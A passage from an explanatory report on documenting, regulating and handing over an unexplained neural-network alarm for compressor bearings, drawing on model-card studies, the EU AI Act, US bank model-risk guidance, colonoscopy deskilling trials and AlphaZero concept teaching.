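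The maintainer can't learn from any of these documents why the network raises a particular alarm, because the developers don't know either. The documents can record only how the network was developed and how it has behaved so far.

### How complete the documents are

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A maintainer most needs the sections on limitations and evaluation.

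Dataset records have a similar gap. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang and colleagues examined 7,433 records on the same site. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a record with every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on what to consider before using the data had the least content. Both studies measured the contents of public documents without checking their accuracy, and companies may keep better records internally.

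Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised*, interviewed 17 people at the bank ING. ING's developers write a technical document for each model that covers its method, inputs, outputs, tests and limitations, as well as the main decisions the team made and the difficulties it met. Colleagues review the document, and one data scientist said that it helps pass knowledge to new team members.

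One IT manager at ING estimated that people spend 70% of their time writing documents to show that their code complies. Some teams had written useful templates, but the rest of the bank couldn't access them. Interviewees also said that regulation ruled out unexplained models in most situations, so even explainable models needed this paperwork.

At ING, some handovers also involved rewriting the model. A specialist team might build a prototype in one programming language, and an engineering team would then rebuild it in another for daily use. The new version may prepare its inputs slightly differently, and nobody would notice the difference by reading an unexplained model. The receiving team can check for such differences by running the same stored inputs through both versions and comparing the outputs.

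Assurance cases can have gaps too. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the contractor had left 40% of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case open and another 30% unclassified. Many people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Plant staff could easily make the same assumption about a network that has run for five years without a serious miss.

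### Annex IV of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes much of this documentation compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 11 requires the provider to write it before the system goes on the market or into use, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists nine items to include.

| Annex IV item | What it would cover for the compressor alarm |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, required hardware, connections to other systems, user interface and instructions |
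| 2. Development | Design choices and assumptions, origin and labelling of the sensor records, human oversight, planned changes, cybersecurity, and signed and dated test reports |
| 3. Operation and control | Expected accuracy, limits, foreseeable harmful outcomes and the inputs the network needs |
| 4. Performance measures | Why the detection and false-alarm rates are suitable measures |
| 5. Risk management | Hazards, their assessment and the measures against them |
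| 6. Changes | What the provider has altered during the system's life |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or other solutions used instead |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the provider's formal statement that the system complies |
| 9. Monitoring after release | The plan for checking performance in use |

A provider can supply all of this for an unexplained model. The second item includes the "general logic" of the system, but the compressor's engineers could describe the network's structure, cost function and training without knowing why any one alarm sounds. The same item also covers how the provider obtained, selected and labelled the data. Describing that is more likely to reveal the logging-rate fault, if whoever does so talks to the technicians.

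The documentation required by Annex IV of the Act is mainly for regulators and the bodies that assess conformity. The provider must keep it available to national authorities for ten years, but a company that buys the system is entitled only to the instructions for use. If the company wants the labelling procedure or the test reports, it needs to ask for them in the contract. A plant that builds an alarm for its own use counts as the provider and must write the documentation itself.

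### From a supplier to the company that runs the model

If the plant had bought its network, the supplier could hand over the parameters, test results and instructions, but not an explanation, because it wouldn't have one. If the plant asked why the alarm missed a failure, the supplier's engineers could offer only a hypothesis. They could test it better than the plant could, because they would have the training records and hear about failures at other plants. If the supplier went out of business, the plant could keep running the network with the parameters, but couldn't retrain it without the training records and software.

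US banks buy many models, and their supervisors used to give detailed advice on this problem. In a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked for documentation that would let someone unfamiliar with a model understand how it works, its limits and its main assumptions. They also advised banks to keep as much knowledge of a supplier's model in-house as possible and to plan for losing the supplier.

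On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance, SR 11-7, with a shorter text, SR 26-2. Under the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sound practice still includes understanding the design, development data and performance of a supplier's model, even if the supplier withholds its code. Banks should also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and justify and record any adjustments they make to the model.

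The agencies' advice on documentation is now much weaker. They state that adequate documentation helps to keep operations going, track recommendations and exceptions, and repair models. They no longer ask whether a reader unfamiliar with a model could understand it, and they have dropped the advice about losing a supplier.

*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares the new guidance with the 2011 version. Validation still consists of assessing whether the model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. The agencies also kept "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed. They cut the detailed passages on checking code and on analysing cases in which staff overrode a model, and they put less weight on separating the people who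 validate models from those who build them.

The agencies now accept that evaluating an unexplained model's theoretical basis may be impractical, and suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. A bank that uses feature attribution for this purpose still has to check whether the scores accurately reflect how the model works, which the guidance doesn't discuss.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose controls under their general risk management. SR 26-2 therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that drafts the refusal letters. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced an upcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds.

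The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. A bank or a compressor plant can still use the 2011 criterion that documentation should be clear to a reader unfamiliar with the model, which is the better criterion for a handover.

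### From experts to the model

The first network learned to detect the compressor technicians' suspicions from the logging rate, though the technicians hadn't intended to teach it this. It did not learn the reasons for those suspicions. One technician may have heard a faint grinding noise, for example, but none of the 40 channels recorded sound.

If that technician retires, the plant loses his knowledge of the noise. If the system used readable rules, the bearing specialist could notice that none of them mentioned sound and ask him about it before he left. Nobody can check a neural network for missing expertise in this way. A manager who hears that the network "learned from our best people" may let them go without knowing which parts of their knowledge it contains.

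The staff who remain also get less practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who automate a process leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. Operators must watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does. Their skills fade without use, but they need more skill than usual when they take over because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned by running it manually, while later operators lack that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

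Her argument applies well to the compressor. If a failing bearing produces about ten failure hours, one machine has roughly one failing bearing a year. An operator who joins after the alarm is installed might see five in five years, and the network would probably have flagged most of them before the operator noticed them.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Researchers have tried to measure this loss of skill in medicine. Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool to help find them in late 2021. The tool came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided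 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while doctors got used to it.

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were comparable, about one patient in 17 had adenomas that the doctors missed but would have detected a few months earlier.

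The groups weren't quite comparable. The later patients were younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They couldn't fully adjust for the reason for the examination because it was missing for 37% of patients. No group of doctors worked without the tool over the same winter, so a seasonal change could also have contributed.

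Workload is another possible cause. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with the tool, had risen from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The real rise may have been larger, because the second figure leaves out those first 100 examinations at each centre. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, although these growths were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate fall.

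Even if the tool was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may simply look less carefully on days without the tool because they have its help on other days. In either case, a trial that compares aided and unaided days at the same centre could overstate the tool's benefit, because introducing the tool would have made the unaided results worse.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost clinical skill. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used a detection tool, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial tracked how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less well-established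 measure than adenoma detection.

| Endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the tool was removed were 0.93 times those before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding estimate in the Polish study was 0.69, so the Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of that size. But the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the two studies measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after a tool is removed. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline, though doctors may improve over three years for many other reasons.

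The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool, but almost none of the gain remained once they lost it (odds ratio 1.03). The analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement. Still, months of seeing where the tool placed its marks apparently did little to teach them to find polyps without it.

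The practical response is to keep people practising. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* includes requirements for maintaining competence as well as acquiring it. Technicians at the plant could write down their estimate of a bearing's wear without seeing the network's output, then open the bearing and measure it. To detect a fall as large as the Polish one, the plant would need about 820 judgements from each period. Most of these will have to be based on stored recordings, because the plant opens far too few bearings.

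### From the model to people: chess concepts from AlphaZero

If a model can do something that no person can, its operators may want to learn from it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program explores how the game might continue.

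The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that the program chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They recorded the network's activations at each step *t*, written *z*⁺ for the chosen line and *z*⁻ for a rejected one. Then they looked for a direction *v* in the space of activations that separated the two:

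minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping it small sets most of them to zero, so the direction involves few activations. An all-zero *v* would satisfy the formula as written, so a solver also needs some minimum gap between the lines. Each direction is a candidate concept, which might correspond to an idea such as restricting the opponent's pieces before attacking.

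The researchers filtered the candidate concepts in two ways. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving that concept. The earlier version practised on examples of the concept and then tried new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For those that passed, practising on examples of the concept helped the earlier version more than practising on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

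The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and checked which set's activations better reproduced the concept's direction. They dropped concepts that the activations from human games reproduced as well or better, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no verbal description of the concepts. Finally they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

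| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. A grandmaster who at first solved none of its four puzzles later solved two of four new ones. Another concept favours space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but didn't find its move in a new puzzle afterwards.

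All four players improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. The later puzzles may also have been easier, and no comparison group solved both sets without the lesson. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared concept examples with random positions, but they didn't repeat this comparison with the grandmasters. The players may have learned the concepts, or only that AlphaZero tends to play moves that people consider unnatural.

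The study shows that such teaching may be possible, but four grandmasters are too few to show how well it works on average, and their results don't show whether a club player could follow the same lessons. The study also doesn't show whether the grandmasters won more games or remembered the ideas a month later.

### Explanations that create knowledge in maintenance

Researchers in XPM, a European project on explainable predictive maintenance, want industry to use explanations of models to learn about its machines. In *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?*, Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023) argue that companies often collect data before deciding how to use them. They end up with noisy, unlabelled records that nobody fully understands, so the data are a black box as well as the model. An accurate model may have found patterns in those records that would help engineers understand the machine.

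Bobek and colleagues make four demands of future explanation methods. Explanations should produce new knowledge rather than only confirm what an expert already believes. Experts should be able to put their own knowledge and questions into the system. They should also be able to check an explanation against what they know and dispute it. Someone should be able to act on the explanation, for example by changing a maintenance procedure.

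The paper's examples show how far current methods are from meeting these demands. On metro trains, rules can identify which sensor is behaving abnormally but not the root cause, and a vague explanation can lead a maintenance team to leave the faulty part in place. At wind farms, a popular method called LIME can give different explanations for nearly identical readings. The paper is a short argument with no experiment, so it gives no evidence that methods that met these demands would teach engineers anything.

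The demand for new knowledge also creates a difficulty, because an explanation that surprises a bearing specialist may reflect either an unknown sign of wear or another shortcut. The finding that a high logging rate predicts failure was new to the engineers and true of their records, but it taught them nothing about bearings. Vinuesa and colleagues also hope that people can learn from models, but warn that explanations can give a false sense of understanding. AlphaZero's advice was easier to trust because AlphaZero had already beaten strong opponents, whereas nobody has shown that the compressor network predicts failure better than the specialist.

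The plant therefore needs to test a surprising explanation on the machine. Suppose an attribution method suggests that the network responds to a temperature difference between two bearings in the first ten minutes after a start. The engineers run worn and sound bearings on the test rig and measure that difference. If it distinguishes the worn bearings from the sound ones, they add it to the technicians' inspection procedure, where it will remain useful after the plant retires the network.

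*Symbolic regression* can help with this step. It searches for a short formula that fits the data or a model's outputs. If it expressed the network's response as a formula in terms of two temperatures and a time, an engineer could compare it with the physics of friction and heat.

### A handover record for the compressor

The outgoing engineer writes the following record for her successor. It refers to the longer documents and is short enough to read in ten minutes.

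| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and authority | Recommends a shutdown to the operator. It cannot stop the machine, change the load or cancel the vibration trip. |
| Conditions of use | Readings stored once a minute, with the present sensors, bearings and oil. Treat cold starts with caution, because networks trained from different starting parameters have disagreed about them. |
| Test results | Caught 190 of 200 failure hours and raised false alarms in 1% of normal hours. The failure hours may come from only 20 bearings, so the true miss rate could be much higher than 5%. |
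| Logging-rate fault | The first network treated a high logging rate as a sign of failure, because technicians raised the rate when they suspected a bearing. With 150 of those hours reduced to one reading a minute, its catches fell from 148 to 110. Deleting the channel does not cure this, since peak vibration also rises with the number of readings. |
| If logging changes | Replay the stored failure hours at the new rate before switching any machine over. |
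| Temporary rule | Request an inspection when average vibration has risen for three days. We added it while the first network was unreliable. Test the system without it before removing it. |
| Hidden dependency | The stores department orders spare bearings from the failure probability in the log file. |
| Unknown | Why the network missed those ten hours, and whether it misses the same failures as the vibration trip. |
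| Rollback | The previous version, with its threshold and sensor list, is in the release archive. The shift supervisor may order a rollback at night. |
| People | The technicians who logged the old failures, the bearing specialist, and their telephone numbers. |

The entry on what nobody knows may be the most useful. Without it, a successor who finds no explanation for the ten misses might assume that one exists and spend weeks looking for it.

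### A handover test

A successor can find this record clear and still be unable to look after the network. The plant should therefore test the successor while the outgoing engineer is still there to fill any gaps.

For the first part of the test, an examiner chooses 80 stored hours in which vibration alone is a poor predictor of the network's output, since otherwise anyone who knows compressors could pass. The examiner divides the hours at random into two sets of 40, each with 20 hours in which the network raised an alarm. The newcomer predicts the network's output for one set before the handover, then reads the record, works through past cases with the outgoing engineer and predicts the output for the other set. The grandmasters followed the same sequence, but here the sets are divided at random, so the second can be easier only by chance.

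The pass mark for the second set is 30 out of 40. Someone who guesses would pass about once in 1,000 attempts, while someone who is right 80% of the time would pass in about 84% of attempts.

The outgoing engineer takes the test as well. If she scores 34 and the newcomer scores 22, she knows something that she hasn't passed on. If both score 22, a longer handover won't help. Nobody at the plant can predict the network in these conditions, and the operators need to know that.

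The newcomer also predicts the effect of changes, such as whether an alarm would clear if the oil were 10°C cooler. The examiner can check each prediction by changing the stored reading and running the network.

For the second part of the test, the examiner prepares three copies of the system away from the working compressor. In the first, the examiner relabels every failure hour soon after a start as normal and retrains the network, which then misses many such failures. In the second, the examiner leaves the network unchanged but swaps two temperature channels before they reach it. The third copy is sound and misses only the failures the system ordinarily misses. The newcomer gets the copies in random order, with the training records and several missed failure hours for each, and isn't told how many copies are faulty.

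For each of the three copies, the newcomer has to decide whether the fault is in the training, the data connections or neither because the copy has no fault. Someone guessing would get all three right one time in 27. To pass, the newcomer must also predict what correcting the suspected cause will do, then correct it and check the prediction. The examiner checks whether the newcomer saves the evidence before changing anything, and whether operators would have heard in time that they couldn't rely on the alarm.

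The examiner shouldn't plant the logging-rate fault, because the newcomer has just read about it. The relabelled hours are a better test of the same lesson, that the way people made the records can mislead the network.

A plant that buys its network from a supplier can run the prediction test and swap the temperature channels, but it can't introduce a training fault without the supplier's records and training software. Before buying, it could add a contract term requiring the supplier to prepare the faulty copy.
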